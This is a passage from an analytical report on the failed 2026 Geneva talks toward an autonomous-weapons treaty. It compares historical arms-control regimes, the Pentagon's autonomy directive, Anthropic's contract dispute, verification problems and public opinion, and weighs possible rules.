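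Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the main parts of that proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark words they have not agreed on. One suggested alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the language of the 2023 mandate. Delegates had also qualified the protocol's purpose so that it would mainly clarify existing law.

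On Friday afternoon a new draft used the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to agree to negotiations of any kind. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the protocol in favour of an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The conference ended shortly before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes reporting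 by the Guardian.

Under the mandate adopted that morning, the expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. It will then recommend whether this should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Decisions at every stage require consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028, as they could in 2026.

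The change of verb matters less than the loss of "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions", because a mandate to "elaborate" can still produce a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by Russia itself, that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty in 2024. Unlike the Geneva group, that committee knew from the start what kind of document it was writing.

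Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. It is one compared with the 2021 mandate, because the group must now draft a whole instrument rather than possible measures. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but also spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

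### Where the countries at war stand

| Country | UN vote, 2023 | UN vote, October 2026 | Position on a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Against | Sees no need for new rules; refused to "negotiate" |
| United States | In favour | Against | Wants a voluntary instrument after five more years of work |
| Israel | Abstained | Against | Opposes a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots |
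| Iran | Abstained | Did not vote against | Belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which has called for a treaty |
| Ukraine | In favour | Did not vote against | Has backed UN resolutions on human control while testing drones that select targets |

Russia and the United States, which support opposite sides in Ukraine, agreed on this issue. Part of the American change since 2023 may be due to differences in the resolutions, because it is easier to vote for a report than for negotiations. The rest probably reflects the change of administration in 2025, though American diplomats under President Biden already preferred voluntary rules.

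The positions of Ukraine and Iran are less clear. Neither was among the five countries that voted against the resolution in October, but either may have abstained or not voted. Iran's membership of the Non-Aligned Movement is weak evidence of its position, since Belarus and North Korea are also members and voted against the resolution. Ukraine's choice is more awkward because it needs the goodwill of European governments that want human control, while its army wants weapons that jamming cannot stop.

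### The case against a treaty

The objectors mainly argue that existing law is enough. Every army must already distinguish soldiers from civilians and call off attacks that would cause excessive harm, whatever technology it uses. Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions. The bombing of the school in Minab gives this argument some support, because officers apparently neglected a duty they already had. But existing law leaves some important questions about autonomous weapons open. For example, Sari and the ICRC disagree on whether an operator must finish verifying a target before activating the weapon, and a treaty could settle that.

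In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be indiscriminate by nature. That is a good argument against banning the whole category, since a Harpy that attacks radars in open country may endanger fewer civilians than an artillery barrage. It is a weaker argument against a duty to keep human control, because that duty does not depend on the weapons being indiscriminate. The paper added that "appropriate use of autonomous functions" can reduce the risk to civilians. This could well be true, but governments still have to decide what use is appropriate, and supporters of a treaty want to define that.

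Washington also prefers voluntary rules because governments can adopt them quickly and revise them as the technology changes. A treaty signed in 2028 could be out of date by the time enough countries had ratified it. But a government can abandon a voluntary rule just as quickly, and is most likely to want to during a war.

The most practical American objection is that a treaty would create different rules for the states that ratified it and those that did not. Ukraine made the same complaint when it suspended the landmine treaty, which Russia had never joined. A voluntary instrument would not legally bind Ukraine, which is a serious reason for a country facing invasion to prefer one, even though it would not make Russia behave better.

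Turkey, a major exporter of armed drones, had partly commercial concerns. Its delegate wanted it on record that the report would not restrict legitimate research and industry, or require anyone to share source code or training data. Without access to some of that code or data, however, outsiders could hardly check whether a weapon obeys a rule.

### The Pentagon's own rule

The United States opposes binding rules abroad but has had its own written policy since 2012. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each attack, though people often read it that way. In 2018 the American delegation told the Geneva group that "appropriate" is a flexible standard that can differ between weapons and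 even between functions of one weapon. A commander who decides where, when and why to release a drone may therefore have exercised enough judgment, even if the drone then picks the vehicle it hits.

The directive mainly sets procedures. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before full development begins and again before troops receive them. Engineers must test each weapon under realistic conditions. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or request instructions. Systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, such as the Phalanx gun, are exempt from the review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

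Several of these requirements resemble the limits on time and area in the draft presented at the Geneva meeting. The American government therefore objects less to the substance of such limits than to letting other governments hold it to them. A defence secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, so in 2023 lawmakers required the Pentagon to report any change within 30 days. In 2024 they added an annual report on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These laws give Congress information but do not set a minimum level of human judgment. American plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command suggest that the reviewers will have many more weapons to assess.

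### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's answer

AI companies have also tried to set limits. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. By then several competitors were also seeking military work.

Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon on the condition that nobody use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree and threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for companies that might let an enemy sabotage military systems.

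The Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude in either of the forbidden ways, but it objected to a private supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. That is a reasonable point in a democracy, where voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company could not accept the new terms in good conscience. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI was too unreliable to run them. Like Ukraine's practice of having a pilot confirm the target, the company's limit on them was mostly a precaution that would lapse once the software improved.

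On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next morning, reportedly with Claude still running in the Maven system. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticizing it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law, which left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts while the case continued.

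OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Its published terms forbid using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate human judgment, this condition adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules and would weaken if the Pentagon relaxed the directive.

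A supplier's refusal can delay a practice, especially if the customer has built its systems around that supplier's product, but it cannot prevent the practice for long if a competitor will accept the contract. Several companies refusing together would have more influence, but each would gain by accepting the contract while the others refused.

### A treaty made elsewhere

Many campaigners now want to leave the CCW. Løvold concluded after the November conference that serious governments would have to look for rules elsewhere. Belgium had warned in October that failure would damage confidence in the forum. Russia calls discussion in any other forum counterproductive, and Britain says the CCW is uniquely suited to the subject.

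Governments have two ways to leave the Geneva talks. A few of them could invite others to write a treaty, as Canada did with landmines, or the General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer found no government willing to lead such an effort, but the seven states behind the October proposal could now lead one. The Assembly has got around a veto before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. The treaty's supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3.

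An outside treaty could be much stronger than anything Russia would accept. It might, for example, ban autonomous weapons that target people and require armies to record how each attack was authorized. But Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out, and the five countries that have just left the landmine treaty probably would too. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

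The treaty could still affect the countries at war through their suppliers. If members that make chips, cameras or drone engines refused to sell them for forbidden weapons, those countries would pay more and wait longer for parts. The Nvidia modules in the wreckage at Zaporizhzhia suggest that some parts would still get through. European members of NATO would also have to decide whether their troops could fight beside American units using weapons that the treaty prohibited.

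Leaving now would also have a drawback. Russia and the United States have grudgingly accepted the September definition, but they would have no reason to stand by it if others used it in a treaty they opposed. Supporters could instead draft in Geneva until 2028 and take the text to the General Assembly if consensus fails, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty. That plan works only if the text is still worth adopting by then, and supporters gave up much of what they wanted in September and again in November to keep Russia and the United States on board.

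## What the cases share and where they differ

The attempts to restrain weapons since 1899 had different authors, forms and results. The table compares fourteen of them and adds autonomous weapons in the last row. "Military value" means how useful armed forces thought the weapon was at the time. "Detecting a breach" means what victims and outsiders could find out about a breach without the attacker's help.

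| Restraint | Object or conduct | Large-scale use before | When agreed | Made by | Military value | Detecting a breach | Great-power support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | Object | None | In peace | Later belligerents | Unknown | Easy | Most, not the US | Failed in 1915 |
| Submarine pledges, 1915–16 | Conduct | Some | During war | A belligerent, under a neutral's threat | High | Easy | US demanded them | Lasted months |
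| Gas, 1925 | Object | Yes | After war | Former belligerents | Medium | Easy | Most; US joined in 1975 | Held in Europe in 1939–45, failed in Ethiopia and China |
| Submarines, 1936 | Conduct | Yes | After war | Former belligerents | High | Fairly easy | All | Collapsed in 1939–41 |
| City bombing, 1939 | Conduct | Some | During war | Belligerents, at a neutral's request | High | Damage easy, intent hard | Britain, France, Germany | Lasted about eight months |
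| Nuclear non-use, from 1950 | Object, by habit | Two bombs | During war | One belligerent | Very high | Very easy | No treaty | No use since 1945 |
| Germ weapons, 1972 | Object | Little | During war | A belligerent and others | Low | Hard | US, Soviet Union, Britain | Soviet Union cheated |
| Herbicides, 1975 | Mostly object | Yes | After US withdrawal | One former belligerent | Medium | Easy | US only | Still stands, barely tested |
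| Environmental modification, 1977 | Conduct | One campaign | After war | US, Soviet Union and others | Low | Hard | US, Soviet Union | No known breach |
| Area bombing, 1977 | Conduct | Yes | After war | Belligerents and bystanders | Falling | Damage easy, intent hard | All but the US | Partly obeyed, helped by accurate weapons |
| Gas, 1993 | Object | Yes | After war | Mostly bystanders | Medium | Gas easy, culprit harder | All | Declared stocks gone; Syria cheated |
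| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Object | None | In peace | Bystanders and great powers | Low | Fairly easy | All | No known breach |
| Landmines, 1997 | Object | Yes | In peace | Mostly bystanders | Medium | Easy | US, Russia, China outside | Use fell; five left, Ukraine suspended |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Object | Yes | In peace | Mostly bystanders | Medium | Easy | US, Russia, China outside | No known use by members; Lithuania left |
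| Autonomous weapons | Mainly conduct | Beginning | Not agreed | – | Uncertain, rising | Hard | US and Russia oppose negotiations | No rule yet |

Another historian could fill in some cells differently. Military value is the most doubtful column, because a weapon that armies gave up tends to look less useful in hindsight. The rows also overlap, since three concern gas and each gas treaty borrowed from the one before. Seven features with two values each can combine in 128 ways, so fourteen cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature. A table like this can refute a claim that something never happens, but it can't establish how often it happens. Scholars also disagree about how to tell a strong norm from a weak one. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a review chapter, finds that assessments vary widely and often lead to competing conclusions.

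### Why bans seem to outlast rules on use

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, made a much longer comparison, from the poisoned arrows of ancient India to cluster munitions. They explain success by how much states want restraint and whether it is feasible. How much states want it depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value. For restraint to be feasible, states need a clear line, the practical ability to stay behind it and some way to see whether others do. It also helps if only a few states have to agree. Scharre and Lamberth build on earlier lists of conditions by Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both treat a weapon's effectiveness as perhaps the biggest obstacle to a rule.

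A rule's legal status seems to have little effect on whether countries follow it. Countries at war have broken binding treaties, while the members of the Australia Group have largely kept to export limits that are not legally binding. Scharre and Lamberth argue that in wartime, fear of retaliation in kind restrains armies more than international disapproval does.

Their most useful finding for autonomous weapons is that complete bans have usually done better than rules that allow a weapon against only some targets. The table fits this pattern. The submarine and city-bombing rules of 1915 to 1939 all limited how weapons could be used, and all broke down in war. But those rules also covered weapons that navies and air forces thought could decide a war, whereas most of the bans covered weapons of low or medium value. Either clear wording or low value could therefore explain why the bans did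 better. Nuclear weapons are the only very valuable weapons in the table that states have left unused for decades, partly because they fear nuclear retaliation.

Landmines allow a comparison between regulating a weapon and banning it. Scharre and Lamberth consider the 1980 protocol, which regulated how armies could use mines, unsuccessful. They consider the complete ban of 1997 generally successful, although they wrote before the recent withdrawals from it. The comparison is imperfect because the states that most wanted mines never joined the ban.

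The landmine and cluster munition bans also look simpler than they are, because their drafters put the negotiated exceptions into the definitions. Australia, for example, made sure that it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank charges. Keeping such exceptions out of the public rule left it short enough to stigmatize the weapon. Drafters of a rule on autonomous weapons could do the same, but they would have to define a way of making decisions rather than a physical object.

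### Does wartime use shut out a later rule?

Armies are already trying out weapons that choose their own targets, and some people conclude that the chance of a rule is passing. Gerald Mako put the point strongly in Small Wars Journal in August 2026. In Mako's view, the first state to make fully autonomous attacks normal will change what everyone else expects, and other states will feel pressure to follow even if they would rather keep people in control. Once the weapons have proved effective, reversing course will be extremely difficult. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

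1. When armies use a weapon in war, its use comes to seem ordinary.
2. Armies and industry come to depend on the weapon.
3. States that use the weapon block any rule against it.
4. Therefore no rule against a weapon can form once armies have used it widely in war.

The conclusion follows only if the effects outlast the war and if states that block a rule in one forum can prevent it everywhere.

Use does make a weapon seem ordinary, but that does not support so strong a conclusion. Seven of the fourteen restraints in the table, including the 1925 ban on gas, followed large-scale use, though the delay varied widely. Governments outlawed area bombing 32 years after the Second World War and banned landmines more than fifty years after armies had laid them across Europe and North Africa.

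Soldiers can also turn against a weapon while it is in use, as a minor example from the First World War shows. German troops carried bayonets with a saw on the back edge for cutting wood, which reportedly caused terrible wounds. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Germany withdrew them after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German they caught with one. Nobody negotiated the withdrawal, and Germany gave up almost nothing, since a plain bayonet worked as well.

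Dependence is the strongest part of the argument. Germany's navy in 1917 and Britain's air force in 1942 each believed it had no other way to win, and a weapon that offers the only means to an end is among the hardest to ban. But dependence can be reversed, as it was in Japan. In 1592 tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns into Korea. After the Tokugawa family united Japan in 1603, its government ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city and paid them salaries whether they made guns or not. Output fell to a few hundred guns a year, and Japan largely did without them for some 250 years. However, the Tokugawa rulers controlled the whole country and had ended its civil wars. When American warships arrived in 1853, they faced coastal cannon more than two centuries old. Few governments with a hostile neighbour would risk letting their weapons become so outdated.

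Armies' dependence on autonomy today is easy to overstate. Ukraine and Russia depend on cheap drones and increasingly on terminal guidance, but not yet on drones that choose their own targets. Such drones have substitutes, including drones controlled through an optical cable and drones that follow a target a pilot has marked. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) rates AI as having no substitute, unlike chemical weapons, but that rating covers AI as a whole and is one author's judgment.

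Armies now at war may soon let machines decide to kill, and other armies are learning from them. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) describe smaller wars as testing grounds from which battlefield AI spreads, and report that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange what they learn. They think such wars probably speed up military competition in AI, but don't estimate by how much. Armies would therefore give up less by accepting a rule now than in a few years.

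States that have used a weapon do not always block a rule against it. Britain, France and Germany had all used gas before they signed the 1925 ban, and every major navy accepted the submarine rule of 1936. Governments that have used a weapon may still want a ban if they fear an enemy's use of it more than they value their own. When the main users of landmines and cluster munitions did object, other states wrote the treaties without them. The objectors could not stop those treaties, but the treaties do not bind states that stayed out, so Russia remained free to lay mines in Ukraine.

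A narrower version of the shut-out argument still holds. No belligerent in these cases negotiated a rule against a weapon it was using and valued, and then kept to the rule until the war ended. Germany abandoned its submarine pledges, and Syria switched from sarin to chlorine. The United States stopped spraying Agent Orange in the middle of a war, but it had not negotiated that with anyone. The obstacle in each case was the war itself, so the argument doesn't settle what happens after a war ends.

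The table cannot show how likely a later rule is, because it lists only weapons that somebody tried to restrain. The machine gun and the tank became standard equipment, and no general treaty bans either. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception rather than the rule. If the table included every weapon that armies adopted without serious opposition, the shut-out argument would look like a much better description of what usually happens.

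### How precise should a rule be?

In *Norm challenges and norm death*, Panke and Petersohn (2016) use six case studies to illustrate why some norms disappear under attack while others only shrink. They argue that a norm is in danger when its challengers are stronger than its defenders. It dies if it is precise and the conditions around it are changing, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. If it is vague and conditions are stable, it survives but covers less.

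This can be true even if Scharre and Lamberth are right to want clear lines, because precision has different effects at different times. While states still want restraint, a clear line lets each see whether the others are keeping to it. Once powerful states want to be free of the rule, they cannot reinterpret a clear one, so they break it or withdraw. The duty to put a merchant crew in a place of safety was exact, so submarine captains either fulfilled it or did not, whereas air forces could claim to be respecting the vague limit on bombing while they burned cities. Finland left the treaty that forbids mines "under any circumstances" because it could not reinterpret that wording.

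In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) re-examine four supposedly dead or dying norms, including the one against unrestricted submarine warfare, and argue that such norms become obsolete, change or are replaced rather than die. In their view, even widespread violation does not show that a norm has ended. The submarine rule supports them up to a point, since navies restated it in 1930 after breaking it in 1917, and lawyers revised it again in 1994. But a norm can survive in this sense without saving any crews, so survival in legal manuals is a low standard for anyone who wants armies to obey a rule during a war.

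Panke and Petersohn's theory suggests that the norm in the Geneva text, "control and human judgment", would probably be weakened rather than collapse, because it is vague and its challengers include Russia and the United States. Governments would keep affirming it while reducing what it required, until a brief glance at a screen counted as control. That outcome should worry treaty supporters, but the prediction is not firm because it assumes a stable setting, and military technology is changing too fast for that.

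Violations can also make a norm stronger. Lesch argues this about the prohibition of torture in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (2023), and gives international institutions a central role in the process. The gas treaties are similar, since Iraq's attacks helped to produce the inspections of 1993. How openly a government breaks a norm may matter too. In *Death to Norms* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), the political scientist Charli Carpenter discusses a claim that the United States damaged the norm against torture more by defending its interrogation methods than it would have by merely violating the norm. Carpenter doubts that anyone has proved this, but agrees that denying that a norm applies differs from breaking it secretly. Other governments can respond only to violations they know about.

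### Software updates and missing evidence

Inspectors could examine a weapon's code, but Scharre and Lamberth point out that its owner could change the code as soon as the inspectors left, and could update a whole fleet far faster than a factory could build missiles. Mako adds that armies' own safeguards have the same weakness, because armies approve a weapon when they buy it, and an update or a new sensor a week later may greatly expand what it can do.

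States have always been able to abandon rules on conduct suddenly. Admiral Stark's order moved the American submarine force from lawful to unlawful warfare within hours of Pearl Harbor, and inspecting the submarines could not have prevented it. Software now lets weapons change just as suddenly, so a ban on a type of weapon loses one of its main advantages. An update can also restore a limit overnight, which would make it easy to return to a rule if governments ever wanted to.

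A more serious difference from earlier cases is that a drone attack may leave no visible sign of whether a person chose the target. This weakens the fear of reprisal, which depends on each side being able to see what the other does. It could also lead to reprisals for breaches that never happened, since each army may assume the other is cheating.

Governments have reasons to resist the obvious remedy of opening their weapons to inspection. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who say that the transparency that proves one side's compliance may also reveal weaknesses the other side can exploit. An enemy that knows how a drone recognizes tanks can learn to disguise its own. Better methods may one day let inspectors verify what a program does without reading it, or monitor it continuously for changes. Engineers might also build limits into the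 hardware.

Another approach is to regulate what outsiders can see. Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones hunting people could similarly ban all armed small drones, whatever their software. Such a ban would be far easier to check, but it is unthinkable for Ukraine, which is expected to make millions of these drones this year. Limits on advanced chips would not help much, because the modules found in Zaporizhzhia cost a few hundred dollars.

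Breaches are easier to detect across a whole campaign than in a single attack. If one percent of an army's drones carry forbidden software and its enemy recovers 300 of the army's drones at random, all with readable memories, the chance that at least one carries the software is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Encryption or a self-erasing chip would lower that chance by making memories unreadable. An army that rarely used the forbidden function would also have a good chance of escaping notice.

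### What the public accepts

If inspectors cannot enforce a rule, public disapproval might help to enforce it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) gives the broadest recent evidence. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for the study, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

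The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. People in the other eight countries leaned slightly towards accepting it. The question described a defensive system, which people would probably accept more easily than a drone that hunts individual soldiers.

Jungherr and colleagues also examined which attitudes went with these ratings. People who believed that machines should never make decisions about life and death were less willing to accept the autonomous system. People who believed that AI benefits society were more willing, and this association was about four times as strong when all the measures were put on a common scale. Surprisingly, people who saw AI as risky were somewhat more favourable to its military use. They may have thought that their own country could not do without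 something so powerful, but we cannot tell from a survey taken at one moment.

An experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China suggests that some of the opposition depends on targeting risks. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about these risks affected support in similar ways in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. If people object mainly because the machine might hit the wrong target, their objection will weaken as the software improves.

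There is little evidence from countries at war. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey Ukraine, Russia or Israel, and they questioned Americans a month before the attack on Iran. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes an experiment, planned by researchers in Israel, in which military personnel would make simulated targeting decisions. The results would be more relevant than the opinions of civilians far from any front. For now, nobody can say with confidence whether people under attack care if a human or a machine selects the enemy soldiers their army kills.

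### No autonomous attacks on people

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people draws the clearest line of any rule now under discussion. Like "no gas", it can be stated in a few words, and it covers the use that the public likes least. Every army has infantry to protect, so each would gain if its enemies complied. Armies would also give up little at present, because the known cases of drones choosing human targets are few and disputed, and the software still confuses one side's soldiers with the other's. The rule therefore does fairly well on most of Scharre and Lamberth's conditions.

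The details of a ban on autonomous drones that target people would be awkward, because a drone allowed to attack any military truck will kill the people inside without targeting them. The landmine treaty allowed anti-vehicle mines. A drone treaty would probably have to make a similar compromise, and armies could then do much of their autonomous killing by attacking vehicles.

Proving a violation would be difficult even with a captured drone. Finding software that recognizes people would not be enough, because a drone also needs it to follow a running soldier after a pilot has marked him. Investigators would have to show that the drone could start the attack by itself. A missing antenna would be a clue, but an army could fit an antenna and not use it.

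Russia and the United States do not support the ban, so at first it would bind mostly armies that were not fighting.

### Human approval of every strike

A rule that a person must approve each strike sounds even simpler, and several armies say they already follow it. This makes it easy to agree to, but it would have changed little in Gaza or Minab. Rosen, an analyst interviewed by Responsible Statecraft, argues that the long debate about killer robots has focused on the wrong question, because AI-assisted targeting can harm many civilians even with a human fully "in the loop".

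Armies could follow a strict version of the rule, with enough time for a person to review the evidence, in planned attacks on buildings. They could not follow it when a missile is seconds from a ship or a drone's radio link has failed. The submarine rule collapsed partly because crews could not obey it without endangering themselves, and a rule that ignored jamming would risk collapsing too. Negotiators could exempt missile defence without much harm, since nobody is aboard a missile, but an exemption for jammed drones would cover much of the front in Ukraine.

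Outsiders might sometimes infer from the number of strikes that nobody could have reviewed them properly, but they could not show which strikes were unlawful. Under these conditions, Panke and Petersohn expect a norm to shrink without disappearing. Armies would still require a person to approve each strike, but that person would spend less time considering it.

### Limits on area, duration and target type

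The third proposal lets a machine choose its targets, but only among certain objects, within a certain area and for a certain time. Its great practical advantage is that a drone can stay within these limits without a radio link. A commander sets them before launch, and the drone can still turn itself off after, say, twenty minutes even if its signal is jammed. The Pentagon's directive already requires something similar.

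The rule's weakness is its complexity. Scharre and Lamberth observe that complicated rules have worked best between two parties in peacetime, as in the American and Soviet missile treaties, and this one would have to work among many armies in combat. If each commander may choose the limits, an enemy cannot know what they were. A fixed limit, such as a ban on autonomous attacks inside towns, would be easier to recognize, and the location of the wreckage would help show that an attack took place inside a town. It would still be just as hard to prove that no operator chose the target.

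Some of these limits can be checked against physical evidence. A captured drone's battery or fuel tank shows how long it could have searched, and its warhead suggests what it was meant to destroy. Negotiators could therefore set a maximum flight time for weapons that choose their own targets. But technical limits soon go out of date, so Scharre and Lamberth advise basing rules on new weapons on what a weapon is for, as the laser ban does. The Geneva group left purpose out of its definition, which ruled out the excuse Germany used for gas in 1915. Negotiators who follow Scharre and Lamberth's advice risk allowing that excuse again, while those who set numerical limits will have to revise them every few years, with the consent of every state that can block a change.
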